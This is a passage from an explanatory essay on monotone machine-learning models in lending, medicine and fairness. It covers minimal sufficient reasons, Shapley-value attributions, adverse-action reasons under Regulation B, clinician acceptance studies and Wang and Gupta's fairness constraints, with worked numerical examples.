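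A decision can have several minimal sufficient reasons. An applicant with 4, 4 and 4 would get the loan on income and savings alone, or on savings and tenure alone, and the algorithm returns whichever it reaches first. Listing them all is much harder than finding one. If approval requires any 10 of 20 yes-or-no conditions, the approval of someone who meets all 20 has 184,756 minimal reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a given decision of a monotone classifier with $N$ inputs has more than $N/2$ minimal reasons is NP-complete.

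They also compared their program with Anchor, a popular tool that estimates similar reasons by sampling:

| Data | Cases | Model calls, Anchor | Model calls, monotone method | Anchor reasons with an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy risk | 39 | 1,217 | 24 | 64.1% |
| Diabetes | 69 | 2,967 | 16 | 18.8% |

An exception is any possible input that fits Anchor's reason but gets a different decision. Some of these inputs may describe people who couldn't exist, so the percentages probably overstate how often Anchor would mislead anyone. Both tools gave reasons of about the same length, one or two input features on average.

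Sufficient reasons also depend on the range of each input. If the lender accepts only applicants with an income grade of at least 1, the lowest corner with income free is 1, 3, 2. It scores exactly 9, so savings and tenure become a second sufficient reason for the approved applicant, and tenure is no longer irrelevant. The corner check also requires a known monotone direction for every free input. In a partially monotone model, the lender can keep the unconstrained inputs fixed, which gives a valid reason but perhaps a longer one than necessary.

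### Advice to a refused applicant

Suppose another applicant has grades of 1, 2 and 1, and is refused with a score of 6. Marques-Silva and colleagues define a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of inputs that could change the decision if they took other values. This refusal has three, each a single input, because raising income, savings or tenure to 4 would reverse the refusal by itself, with scores of 9, 10 and 9. Every sufficient reason must share an input with every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the decision could change while the reason still held. The only sufficient reason for this refusal therefore contains all three inputs.

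A monotone model never requires an applicant to worsen a good attribute to gain approval. Let $x$ be the refused applicant and $y$ any approved profile, and for each input take the better of the two values:

$$z_i=\max(x_i,y_i).$$

If a monotone model approves a profile $y$, it also approves the profile $z$ that keeps every improvement in $y$ and drops every deterioration, because $z$ is at least as good as $y$. The approved profile nearest to the applicant therefore never includes a deterioration, as long as each further change increases the distance.

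Software that doesn't look for the nearest profile can still give bad advice. If it shows the refused applicant an approved customer with grades of 4, 4 and 0, the applicant may think that shorter tenure helped. The software can fix this by replacing the 0 with the applicant's own 1, which raises the score from 12 to 13. This fix isn't guaranteed to work for an unconstrained model. The bank's decision tree that Sharma and Wehrheim studied gave a customer a larger loan for a contract of 9 than for one of 10, so the correct advice would be to shorten the contract.

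Exceeding advice based on a monotone model is also safe. If savings of £4,000 would gain approval, so would £6,000, provided nothing else gets worse. An unconstrained model might approve the first amount and refuse the second. Because approval can switch on only once as an input improves, a program can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about ten model calls for a thousand possible amounts.

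The argument assumes that people can change their inputs separately. But a borrower who leaves a mildly late debt unpaid until it is seriously late lowers the count of mildly late debts and raises the count of seriously late ones. A model without pairwise monotonicity can reward this, as Chen and Ye's additive example showed. Chen and Zhang raise the same concern about criminal records, where a heavier penalty for misdemeanours than for felonies could encourage the more serious crime.

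### Attributions with the expected sign

Feature attributions usually rely on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call baseline Shapley, the applicant $x$ is compared with one reference person $x'$. For a set of inputs $S$, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when those inputs have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The attribution to input $i$ is

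$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup i)-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. This is the average change in the output when input $i$ switches to the applicant's value, over all orders in which the inputs could switch.

Only input $i$ changes within each term in brackets. If the model is increasing in $i$ and the applicant's value is higher than the reference value, every term is zero or more, and so is the attribution, which is their average. If the applicant's value is lower, the attribution is zero or less.

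Comparing the refused applicant with a reference person at 3, 3 and 2, who scores 11, gives attributions of −2 for income, −2 for savings and −1 for tenure, which add up to the five-point difference in scores.

Averaging over many reference people, as SHAP software usually does, can give an above-average income a negative attribution even when a higher income never lowers the score. Suppose the score is an income grade times a savings grade, and half of the reference group has grades of 0 and 0 while the other half has 4 and 4. An applicant with an income grade of 3 and a savings grade of 1 gets an income attribution of 1.5 against the first half and −2.5 against the second. The average is −0.5, although the group's average income grade is only 2. Both comparisons have the expected sign, but the income difference has a larger effect in the second because those reference people also have more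 savings.

Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem in methods that use the known inputs to estimate the unknown ones from the data. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model $f=100x+y$ and three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attribution of $y$ is +16.1 for (1, 0) and −7.9 for (1, 1), so raising $y$ increases the output but reduces the attribution of $y$. This happens because every case with $y=0$ has $x=1$. Learning that $y$ is 0 therefore raises the expected output, and $y$ gets credit for the effect of $x$.

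### Demand monotonicity

The example breaks demand monotonicity, the axiom that if a model is non-decreasing in an input, raising that input while holding the others fixed should not lower its attribution. The name comes from economists' work on sharing the cost of a joint service, where a customer who demands more should not pay less. Baseline Shapley obeys the axiom because raising $x_i$ cannot lower $v(S\cup i)$ and has no effect on $v(S)$. Averaging over reference people preserves this property, even when the attribution has a surprising sign. In the income and savings example, raising income from 3 to 4 moves its attribution from −0.5 to 1.

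Friedman and Moulin proved in 1999 that only one cost-sharing method satisfies demand monotonicity together with five other axioms:

- the shares add up to the total;
- sums of functions give sums of shares;
- unused inputs get nothing;
- interchangeable inputs get equal shares;
- units of measurement don't matter.

Sundararajan and Najmi extended the result from cost functions, which always rise, to models in general, where the unique method is baseline Shapley.

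Integrated gradients, another common method, moves all the inputs together from the reference to the applicant's values and adds up the slopes along the way. It satisfies the other five axioms but not demand monotonicity. Suppose a loan limit is the smaller of two amounts, one based on income and one based on savings, and both are zero in the reference case. If the savings amount is £10,000 and the income amount is £9,000, integrated gradients attributes the whole £9,000 limit to income. If the income amount rises to £11,000, it attributes nothing to income, because the savings amount is now the smaller one. Baseline Shapley attributes £4,500 to income in the first case and £5,000 in the second.

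*Explaining Risks* (2025) adds a condition for pairs of inputs. If switching on one input always produces at least as high an output as switching on another, the first input's attribution should be at least as large as the second's. Suppose a borrower has two recent and two old late payments, and the reference person has none. If the model is pairwise monotone, the recent late payments then get at least as much attribution as the old ones.

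### Reasons for refusing credit

When a US lender refuses credit, the applicant is entitled to a statement of the specific, principal reasons under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). The lender can't just reply that the applicant's score was too low. Under the official comments, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help.

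The Bureau changed other parts of the regulation this year but left the section on refusal reasons unchanged. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be discriminatory because of its results, and narrowed two other provisions. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two organisations sued over them in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

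The comments accept two ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable. For the refused applicant, with invented averages:

| Points | Income | Savings | Tenure |
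|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Average just above the pass mark | 3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Average of all applicants | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Income is the main reason by the first method (2 points short) and savings by the second (3 points short).

These methods assume that every factor has its own points, as in an additive model. In such a model, a factor's baseline Shapley attribution, averaged over baseline applicants near the pass mark, is the negative of its shortfall in the table. Attributions extend naturally to boosted trees, but regulators or courts would have to judge whether the results are similar enough.

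Monotonicity helps here because a lender does not have to explain how a factor counted. The lender may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. If the model is monotone in that input, the applicant can safely assume that longer is better. In the earlier credit card example, extra cards raised some borrowers' scores and lowered others', so an applicant given only "number of credit cards" as a reason would not know whether having more or fewer would help.

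The attribution method also affects which reasons a lender gives for a refusal. If a monotone model's prediction is explained by comparing the applicant with a single reference person, the reasons never include a factor on which the applicant is at least as good as that person. Averaging over many reference people can break this guarantee, so a lender who averages should check the signs of the attributions. Methods that fill in inputs from correlated data are riskier still. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a diabetes model that used only three of its ten inputs, and such a method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. A lender who relied on this kind of method could cite a factor that the model didn't use.

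According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will go further from 1 January by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes. With a monotone model, correcting a mistake in the customer's favour can never lower the score.

### Direction without size

Monotonicity fixes the direction of an effect but does little to constrain its size. If the attributions for the refused applicant divide the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) instead of the score, each input gets −1/3, because the second switch turns approval into refusal whatever the order. The signs are the same as before, but income and savings no longer count for more than tenure.

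The size of an attribution also doesn't reliably show which change would help most. For the score that multiplies income by savings, an applicant with income 3 and savings 1 gets an attribution of 1.5 for each input, against a reference of 0 for both. One more grade of savings would add 3 points to the score, but one more grade of income would add only 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses a similar product to argue that Shapley values don't show which change in the inputs would move the prediction most, unless the model is additive.

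Knowing the direction of each input's effect also leaves most of a monotone model undetermined. With six yes-or-no inputs, there are 7,828,354 yes-or-no rules that never turn a yes into a no when an input changes from no to yes. With nine inputs, there are about $3\times10^{41}$. A monotone model with 500 inputs is therefore still opaque. A program can find a sufficient reason for one of its decisions in 1,000 calls to the model, but if approval requires 400 of 500 conditions, every such reason for an approval lists 400 conditions. Only experiments with readers can show whether even short explanations help.

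## Whether people understand and accept monotone models more readily

Monotone models may be easier to understand because people who know a field expect certain directions, such as more risk with more late payments. If a model follows those directions, they can more easily predict what it will do with a new case, and on this view, understanding a model means being able to predict it. *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code* (2021) suggests that a monotone curve may be preferable even when it is less accurate, as it was on three of the paper's four data sets, including the one on credit.

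The argument slides between several meanings of "understand". Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, separate them:

- A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
- It is more justifiable if it breaks fewer of the constraints that come from the user's prior knowledge.
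- It is more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it.

They place monotonicity under justifiability, so a model that respects the expected directions is more justifiable by definition. Only experiments can show whether it is also more comprehensible or more plausible. Their example of a comprehensible model that isn't justifiable is a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply it, but it contradicts what we know about weather. A boosted model made of hundreds of monotone trees can be justifiable without being comprehensible, because it can respect every expected direction and still be too complex to apply by hand.

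Knowing the directions helps with prediction, but not by much. Suppose a loan officer knows that the invented lending rule from the previous section is monotone, but not what the rule is. She has seen it approve the applicant with grades of 4, 3 and 2 and refuse the one with grades of 1, 2 and 1. She can be sure it will approve anyone at least as good as the first applicant on every grade, which covers 6 of the 125 possible profiles, and refuse anyone no better than the second on any grade, which covers another 12. The other 107 could go either way. Seeing more decisions would let her predict more of them with certainty. If the model weren't guaranteed to be monotone, she could be sure only of the profiles she had already seen.

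### Neurologists and rules for detecting dementia

*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) reports the oldest direct test of acceptance. It used patient records from an Alzheimer's disease registry, which held each patient's answers to two standard tests of memory and orientation, along with age, sex and years of education. A program learned to tell mildly impaired patients from normal ones and produced a decision list, a short series of if-then rules to try in order.

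The first rule in one list learned without constraints classifies patients as normal if they have more than five years of education, do not know the date and cannot name a nearby street. A later rule classifies patients as normal if they are over 86 and need more than two attempts to repeat an address. Unconstrained lists contained 4.65 conditions on average, of which 2.13 used a variable in the wrong direction.

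Pazzani and his co-authors give two reasons for these reversals. The program picks each further condition in a rule using only the patients who meet the earlier ones, so the sample shrinks and chance patterns start to look informative. Several conditions also often separate the patients about equally well, and the program has no means of identifying the one that makes medical sense. To fix this, they gave the program the expected direction of each input's effect and had it discard any condition that contradicted it.

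The constraints made no real difference to accuracy, which averaged 90.7 per cent with them and 90.6 per cent without them over 50 trials. Accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent when the researchers reversed the direction of every constraint, so the neurologists' expectations carried some information about the disease.

They then printed 16 lists learned with constraints and 16 learned without them, each on its own sheet, and gave them in random order to two neurologists. The neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients:

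| Average rating | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Neurologist working on the project | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Outside neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The neurologist on the project had been involved for about a year and knew that the aim was to produce comprehensible rules, so those ratings are weak evidence. The outside neurologist did not know the aim and still rated the constrained lists 2.1 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for the project neurologist. Both differences are far too large to be chance variation between lists (p < 0.001). This is evidence of how the same two neurologists would rate other lists from the program, but very little evidence of what a third neurologist would think.

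The experiment did not test comprehension, but comprehension is unlikely to explain the result. The two kinds of list were within 10 per cent of each other in length, and a doctor can apply a list of four or five conditions whether or not it makes sense. The neurologists presumably understood the rule about the date and the street, and disliked it for that reason. The number of wrong-way conditions in a list correlated with willingness at 0.43 in absolute value for one neurologist and 0.62 for the other. The correlations for the number of conditions were 0.21 and 0.02, although most researchers at the time tried to make rules comprehensible by making them short.

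The outside neurologist's 2.38 out of 10 is also low. One of the constrained lists that Pazzani and his co-authors print may help explain it. Its third rule classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, even if they fail every question. The rule follows the researchers' constraint that the likelihood of impairment falls with education. So a rule can satisfy all of a doctor's stated constraints and still be one the doctor would refuse to use.

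A follow-up by the same three researchers, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second data set, on the risk of intellectual disability. Rules learned with constraints were again at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

### Clinicians and predictions of survival

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, studied the question with modern boosted trees and a much larger data set. Their data covered 85,432 men diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiation. The models used 23 inputs to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9 per cent of the patients were.

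To find the expected directions, they asked five clinicians how an increase in each input would affect a patient's chance of survival, with everything else fixed. They kept the inputs for which a majority agreed that the effect always had the same direction, and nine remained after discussion with a clinician on the team. All nine should lower the chance of survival as they rise: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood, and two Gleason grades, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look. Experts do hold expectations about direction, then, but here for fewer than half of the inputs. Some of the other 14, such as the region of the hospital, have no order.

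An XGBoost model trained on 68,345 patients without constraints broke these expectations. Its average predicted survival went up and down as the tumour stage, the PSA level or the secondary Gleason grade increased, even in ranges with plenty of patients. The constrained model had the same AUC, 0.77, and its average predicted survival only fell as each of these increased.

Vallon and her co-authors also trained both models on samples of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, 300 times for each size. The constrained model was more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, and the two were about equally accurate with more. When the researchers reversed the nine directions, the constrained model did significantly worse than the unconstrained one at every size. As the samples grew, the average gap between the two models' predictions for individual patients shrank at first and then levelled off above zero.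 Since the models were about equally accurate on the larger samples, the choice between them could rest on other grounds.

The researchers then tested whether clinicians could recognise the better-behaved model. Six clinicians watched a ten-minute training video, passed a ten-question comprehension check, and then reviewed 36 patients each, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw two bar charts side by side, one per model, showing the five inputs with the largest SHAP attributions. Without knowing how the models differed, they chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction.

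They chose the constrained model for 103 of the 216 patients (47.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 41.2 to 54.2 per cent). This result is compatible with guessing and rules out anything more than a slight preference for the constrained model in this setting. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose. The researchers had made a difference easier to find by using models trained on only 400 patients, picking pairs whose explanations differed a lot, and drawing half of the patients from those with the largest values on the researchers' measure.

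Vallon and colleagues put more weight on the finding that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two explanations for a patient were further apart. The odds rose by about a third for each unit of distance (p = 0.031), and the average distance was about 5. They take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell the two models apart when the difference is large enough. They hope to use such choices to train models, much as developers train chatbots on people's preferences between answers.

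I would not lean on this result too heavily.

The average below 50 per cent and the rising slope together imply that the clinicians chose the unconstrained model more often when the explanations were similar. Monotonicity does not predict this, and if similar explanations had merely been hard to tell apart, the clinicians would have chosen each model about half the time. The regression also adjusts for the pair of models but not for differences between the six clinicians, and because only one clinician saw each patient, there is no way to check whether two would have agreed.

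The format of the charts may explain why the clinicians showed no overall preference. Seeing a violation of monotonicity requires comparing two predictions, such as a higher survival rate for a later stage of cancer with everything else equal. A bar chart for one patient can show how much the stage lowered predicted survival, but not that a later stage would have lowered it less. Even the signs of the bars are unreliable, because attributions averaged over many reference people can have an unexpected sign in a monotone model. The dementia lists, by contrast, stated the wrong directions in plain words. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation, but together they suggest that experts prefer the expected directions when they can see them.

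### Reading curves and following rules

Readers can see the direction of each input's effect in a generalised additive model, because every input has its own curve. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading such curves on a scale from 1 to 9. All the participants had passed a test of reading line graphs. The study used 144 curves, shown without labels and selected from three types of additive model fitted to 20 real data sets.

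The number of peaks and valleys in a curve explained 86.4 per cent of the variation in average effort ratings. A monotone curve has none, so its predicted effort is the lowest possible. The measure is crude because a straight line and a staircase with twenty steps both score zero. Effort ratings also do not test whether people read the curve correctly.

Because the curves had no labels, participants could not know whether a curve ought to rise or fall. A curve in which risk falls with every late payment would have been just as easy to read as one in which it rises. Part of the advantage of monotone curves therefore seems to come from their simplicity rather than from agreement with what people already believe, which the usual argument relies on.

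People also have expectations that monotonicity does not cover. In *The Human Kernel* (2015), participants extended plotted functions beyond the points they had seen, and favoured smoother and simpler continuations. Isotonic regression and boosted trees, however, produce step functions. A loan officer who expects risk to rise gradually might still be puzzled by the lender's curve, which is flat between two and three late payments and then jumps from 13 to 20 per cent.

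Controlled experiments with rules point to other causes of difficulty. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes tasks about an invented alien, so participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. A rule might define "windy" as the alien checking the news or coughing. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a later report on this work, found that newly defined concepts like this slowed people down the most, followed by the length of the explanation, while repeating the same variable made little difference. Monotonicity constraints change none of these much. In the dementia study, they shortened the average list only from 4.65 conditions to 4.30.

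The same experiments suggest where monotonicity might help. Participants were fastest at working out a rule's answer, slower at checking a proposed answer, and slowest and least accurate at judging what would happen if something changed. If a model is monotone, people can sometimes answer these what-if questions without tracing through the rules. For example, if a borrower with two late payments gets a loan, an otherwise identical borrower with one must get it too. But people have to know that the model is monotone to use this shortcut, and they may never notice this from its outputs alone.

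### Approval without understanding

Even if experts reliably preferred monotone models, this would not show that they understood them. Fürnkranz and his co-authors asked 390 crowdworkers which of two rules was more plausible, using pairs that covered similar numbers of cases but differed in length, and collected nearly 3,000 judgements. People did not find the shorter rules more plausible, and in two of the four subject areas they tended to prefer the longer ones, although longer rules take more work to apply.

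They also describe rules about the quality of life in cities. People found it plausible that a city ranks highly because it hosts many events, but implausible that one does because musicians have made records there and at least 22 companies or organisations have a base there. Neither rule contradicts what people know, so consistency with prior knowledge did not guarantee acceptance either.

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) shows more directly that people's approval of a model can differ from their understanding of it. The researchers asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend hypothetical image classifiers, all supposedly 97 per cent accurate. One of the classifiers' tasks was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. For each image, participants saw a highlighted region that supposedly explained the model's decision,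 and a score for how faithfully the explanation reflected the model. The researchers varied the region and the score separately, so some explanations made medical sense but had a score near zero.

The doctors tended to recommend a model if the highlighted region agreed with their medical knowledge, whatever the score. The students tended to follow the score, though not all of the results for non-experts were statistically significant. To test whether expertise explained the difference, the researchers taught only the students how to tell male from female monarch butterflies. On that task the students behaved as the doctors had on the X-rays, and the doctors behaved as the students had.

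A monotonicity constraint makes a model agree with experts' beliefs by construction. If experts generally behave like those doctors, they will trust a constrained model more, even when it is wrong in ways the constraint does not prevent. A model whose predicted survival correctly falls with cancer stage might still predict 80 per cent survival for a group of patients of whom 60 per cent survive.

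This matters most when a clinician has to decide whether to overrule a model. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that clinicians can't judge this without knowing whether the model's predictors fit medical knowledge. Monotonicity partly answers that question, because it fixes the direction of each constrained input's effect, but not how much weight the input gets. Grote also cites many studies in which faulty algorithmic diagnoses misled clinicians, and extra trust would make that worse. He discusses a rival view, reliabilism, which holds that doctors should judge a model as they judge a drug, by whether it works in trials rather than whether anyone can explain it. On that view, the neurologists' ratings would affect whether clinicians adopt a model but would not be a reason to adopt it.

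A constraint can also remove a useful warning. Pazzani and his colleagues acknowledged that violations of expectations might lead to new insights if researchers tried to explain them. The developers of a well-known pneumonia model discovered a problem because they could see that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk (see the section on safety).

### What a better experiment would measure

No published experiment seems to have compared how well people predict the outputs of monotone and non-monotone versions of the same model. General research on explanations can't easily show whether monotone models are easier to predict. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which 25 people formed a better picture of a model's behaviour when it had fewer inputs, a simpler decision boundary and errors that were less random. It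 also cites a survey which found that user studies often disagree about how explanations affect trust, understanding and performance. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), for instance, trust depended most on the model's accuracy and was highest when the system gave no explanation.

A direct test could compare two additive models with the same inputs and about the same accuracy, only one of which is constrained to be monotone. Participants would study the curves and then predict the output for new cases, which measures comprehension as Fürnkranz and his co-authors define it. They would also answer what-if questions and decide when to overrule the model in cases that include some of its mistakes. The researchers would ask separately how willing participants are to use the model, since willingness may not match the other results.

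Half of the participants should see the curves without labels. If they too find the monotone model easier to predict, the cause is its simpler shape. If the advantage appears only with labels, it comes from prior expectations, as is usually assumed. Only some participants should be told that the model is monotone, because the guarantee can help only those who know about it. A few of the constrained directions should be ones that experts believe but the data contradict, to test whether experts miss errors that match their beliefs.

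The sample would have to be larger than in existing studies. A four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 80 per cent correct predictions requires about 290 independent answers for each version, and more in practice because answers from the same person tend to be alike. With its 216 choices, the prostate cancer experiment would have had the same chance of detecting a preference among clinicians only if the true preference was at least about 60 per cent. Recruiting enough specialists would be hard. Vallon and colleagues say they stopped at six clinicians because few people have both the expertise and the time.

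## Monotonicity as a fairness requirement

A lender may require, for fairness alone, that paying on time never count against an applicant, whether or not the rule makes the model more accurate or easier to understand. *Credit Scores* (2024) describes monotonicity requirements on US credit scores as a way to make the scores more transparent and help treat consumers equitably.

In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) state two fairness principles for models whose score decides who receives a benefit. The first is that a model should not penalise good attributes, so more work experience should never lower a job applicant's score. The second is that a model should favour the less fortunate, so a project at a poorer school should score at least as high as an otherwise identical project at a richer one. Each principle becomes a monotonicity constraint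 on one input, with the others held fixed.

They call the principles deontological. Deontological ethics judges an act by whether it respects certain duties, and consequentialist ethics judges it by its results. Most mathematical definitions of fairness compare results across groups, whereas a monotonicity constraint limits how the model may respond to each person. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) similarly describes deontological approaches as concerned with the decision process and not only the outcome. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, describe deontological theories as constraints on the set of permitted actions or policies, and give religious limits on lending money as an example. Constrained training has the same form,

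$$\min_{f\in\mathcal M}\ \text{average loss of } f,$$

where $\mathcal M$ contains only functions that respect the chosen directions. A more accurate function outside $\mathcal M$ is not available at any price. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* takes this view of credit scores and treats a model that breaks the order as inadmissible however well it predicts.

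The same constraint can also have a consequentialist defence. Chen and Zhang object to a law school model that gives too little credit for first-year grades because it might discourage students from working that year. "Deontological" therefore describes the form of the rule, which people can support for deontological or consequentialist reasons.

### The argument for the constraint

Wang and Gupta's case rests on four claims:

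- Some inputs should never count against a person.
- Models trained only for accuracy sometimes count them against people anyway.
- A monotonicity constraint rules this out.
- The constraint costs little accuracy.

The claim about inputs is a moral one, and many of the examples are hard to dispute. A longer parking offence should not bring a smaller fine, and a babysitter should not earn less for working more hours. But the principle that good attributes should not lower a score can conflict with the principle that misfortune should not lower it. For a borrower, the first means that the score should not fall as income rises, and the second means that it should not fall as income drops. A score that satisfies both has to ignore income, so the developer must decide which principle governs each input.

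The constraint does rule out reversals, but only when nothing else about the person changes. Most of the objections below concern that condition.

### Reversals in trained models

Wang and Gupta used data on 27,234 US law students to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam from only undergraduate grades (GPA) and the score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, a neural network rated those with a GPA of 2.7 above those with 3.5. Among students with a GPA of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. Boosted trees and an unconstrained additive model also produced such reversals.

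Such reversals can come from accurate data as well as sparse data. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a GPA of 2.7. Its good students would raise the pass rate at exactly 2.7, and the model would learn a real pattern that is unfair to someone with a 3.5 from another university.

Constraining the additive model in both inputs raised its test accuracy from 94.89 to 94.97 per cent, or about four students in a test set of about 5,400. Since 94.86 per cent of all the students passed, predicting a pass for everyone would be almost as accurate. Accuracy on these data therefore can't show how much the constraint worsens predictions. Chen and Zhang's results are more informative. They used more inputs and data on 18,692 law students, and the AUC was 0.889 both with and without constraints on all six grade-related inputs.

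The credit experiment used the Taiwanese credit card data. An additive model with two inputs, marital status and April's repayment status, predicted a lower default risk for borrowers five or six months behind on payments than for those two or three months behind. Only 122 training cases were three or more months behind, so this reversal came from very little data. One monotonicity constraint removed the reversal, and test accuracy went from 81.55 to 81.60 per cent.

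With 24 inputs and six constraints, however, test accuracy fell from 82.02 to 80.86 per cent. Wang and Gupta attribute the fall to the randomness of the sample, because training accuracy barely changed (82.44 against 82.35 per cent). I doubt that explanation, because the fall amounts to about 70 of 6,000 test borrowers. If both models were tested on the same borrowers, chance in the test sample would plausibly produce a gap that large only if the models disagreed on about 1,200 of them. That is a lot for two additive models with the same inputs and almost the same training accuracy. One pair of training runs isn't enough to be sure, and I discuss evidence from more credit data sets later.

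Chen and Zhang compared additive neural networks with and without monotonicity constraints in criminology, education, health care and finance. The constraints applied to single inputs and to pairs of inputs, such as recent and old delinquencies. The AUC barely changed on the Broward County records (0.715 to 0.717) or on home-equity credit applications (0.800 to 0.801).

Their medical data covered 470 lung cancer patients, 70 of whom died within a year of surgery. The unconstrained model treated a cough as a stronger sign of danger than coughing up blood or being short of breath. Constraints on these pairs raised the AUC from 0.648 to 0.662, but with only 16 deaths in the test set, the standard error is about 0.08. Neither version identified any of the 16. Chen and Zhang say they are not experts in the field and invite experts to add further constraints.

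Training for accuracy doesn't always produce reversals. The credit model in *Credit Scores* satisfied the usual monotonicity requirements without any explicit constraint.

### Equal records and unequal averages

Group definitions of fairness compare averages. Statistical parity requires the average score, or the approval rate, to be the same in every group. Equal opportunity requires the same approval rate across groups among people who would turn out well, such as applicants who would repay. Wang and Gupta use one-sided versions, which are violated only if the better-off group has the higher average or approval rate.

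Favouring the less fortunate at every record does not guarantee either. Suppose a lender gives these scores:

| | Weak record | Strong record | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer applicants | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Richer applicants | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

Poorer applicants score 0.1 higher than richer applicants with the same record. But 80 per cent of poorer applicants have weak records and 80 per cent of richer ones have strong records, so the richer group's average score is 1.5 times as high, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. If the lender approves scores above 0.5, it approves 20 per cent of the poorer group and 80 per cent of the richer one. Equal opportunity also fails. If 90 per cent of people with strong records and 50 per cent of people with weak ones would repay, whatever their group, the lender approves 31 per cent of the poorer applicants who would repay and 88 per cent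 of the richer applicants who would.

Wang and Gupta prove that monotonicity nevertheless limits the gap. Let $x$ be the record, and let $P_r(x)$ and $P_p(x)$ be the shares of richer and poorer applicants who have it. Suppose scores are never negative, poorer applicants never score lower at the same record, and $P_r(x)\le C\,P_p(x)$ for every $x$. Then

$$\sum_x f(x,r)P_r(x)\ \le\ \sum_x f(x,p)P_r(x)\ \le\ C\sum_x f(x,p)P_p(x).$$

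The left side is the richer group's average, and the right side is $C$ times the poorer group's. The first inequality follows from monotonicity and the second from the limit on the ratio of the shares.

In the example, strong records are four times as common among richer applicants, so $C=4$. The three quantities are 0.60, 0.70 and 1.60. The actual ratio of 1.5 is within the bound, but the bound doesn't restrict this lender, because scores that can't exceed 1 can't average 1.60. If 55 per cent of richer applicants and 50 per cent of poorer ones had strong records, $C$ would be 1.1 and the richer group's average could be at most 10 per cent higher. No tighter bound holds in general, because a lender who gives 1 to every strong record and 0 to every weak one, whatever the group, satisfies the constraint and produces averages of 0.80 and 0.20, a ratio of exactly 4.

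Parity doesn't imply monotonicity either. In Wang and Gupta's example, a sports team selects every man above the middle height and every woman below it. If men and women had the same height distribution, the selection rates would be equal, yet at every height the team would accept one sex and reject the other. Statistical parity and equal opportunity don't use $x$, so they can't detect this.

Adding the constraint can widen some gaps between groups. Wang and Gupta prove that replacing a score with its closest monotone version never increases the average gap between neighbouring groups, because that average depends only on the two extreme groups, and isotonic regression never raises the first value or lowers the last. But the worst gap can grow if there are three or more groups. Suppose people with strong records score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 at low, middle and high poverty, and everyone with a weak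 record scores 0.2. The constraint changes all three strong scores to 0.8. If strong records make up 20, 80 and 20 per cent of the three groups, the middle group's average lead over the high-poverty group rises from 0.28 to 0.36.

In practice the gaps fell. Wang and Gupta used 619,327 funding requests that teachers had posted on the site DonorsChoose, and predicted which ones the site would label "exciting". They required the score not to fall with the school's poverty level or with the number of students the project would reach. The gaps below are the largest advantages of any richer group of schools over a poorer one, in percentage points:

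| Inputs | Constraints | AUC | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.517 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.518 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 28 | 0 | 0.746 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 28 | 2 | 0.746 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

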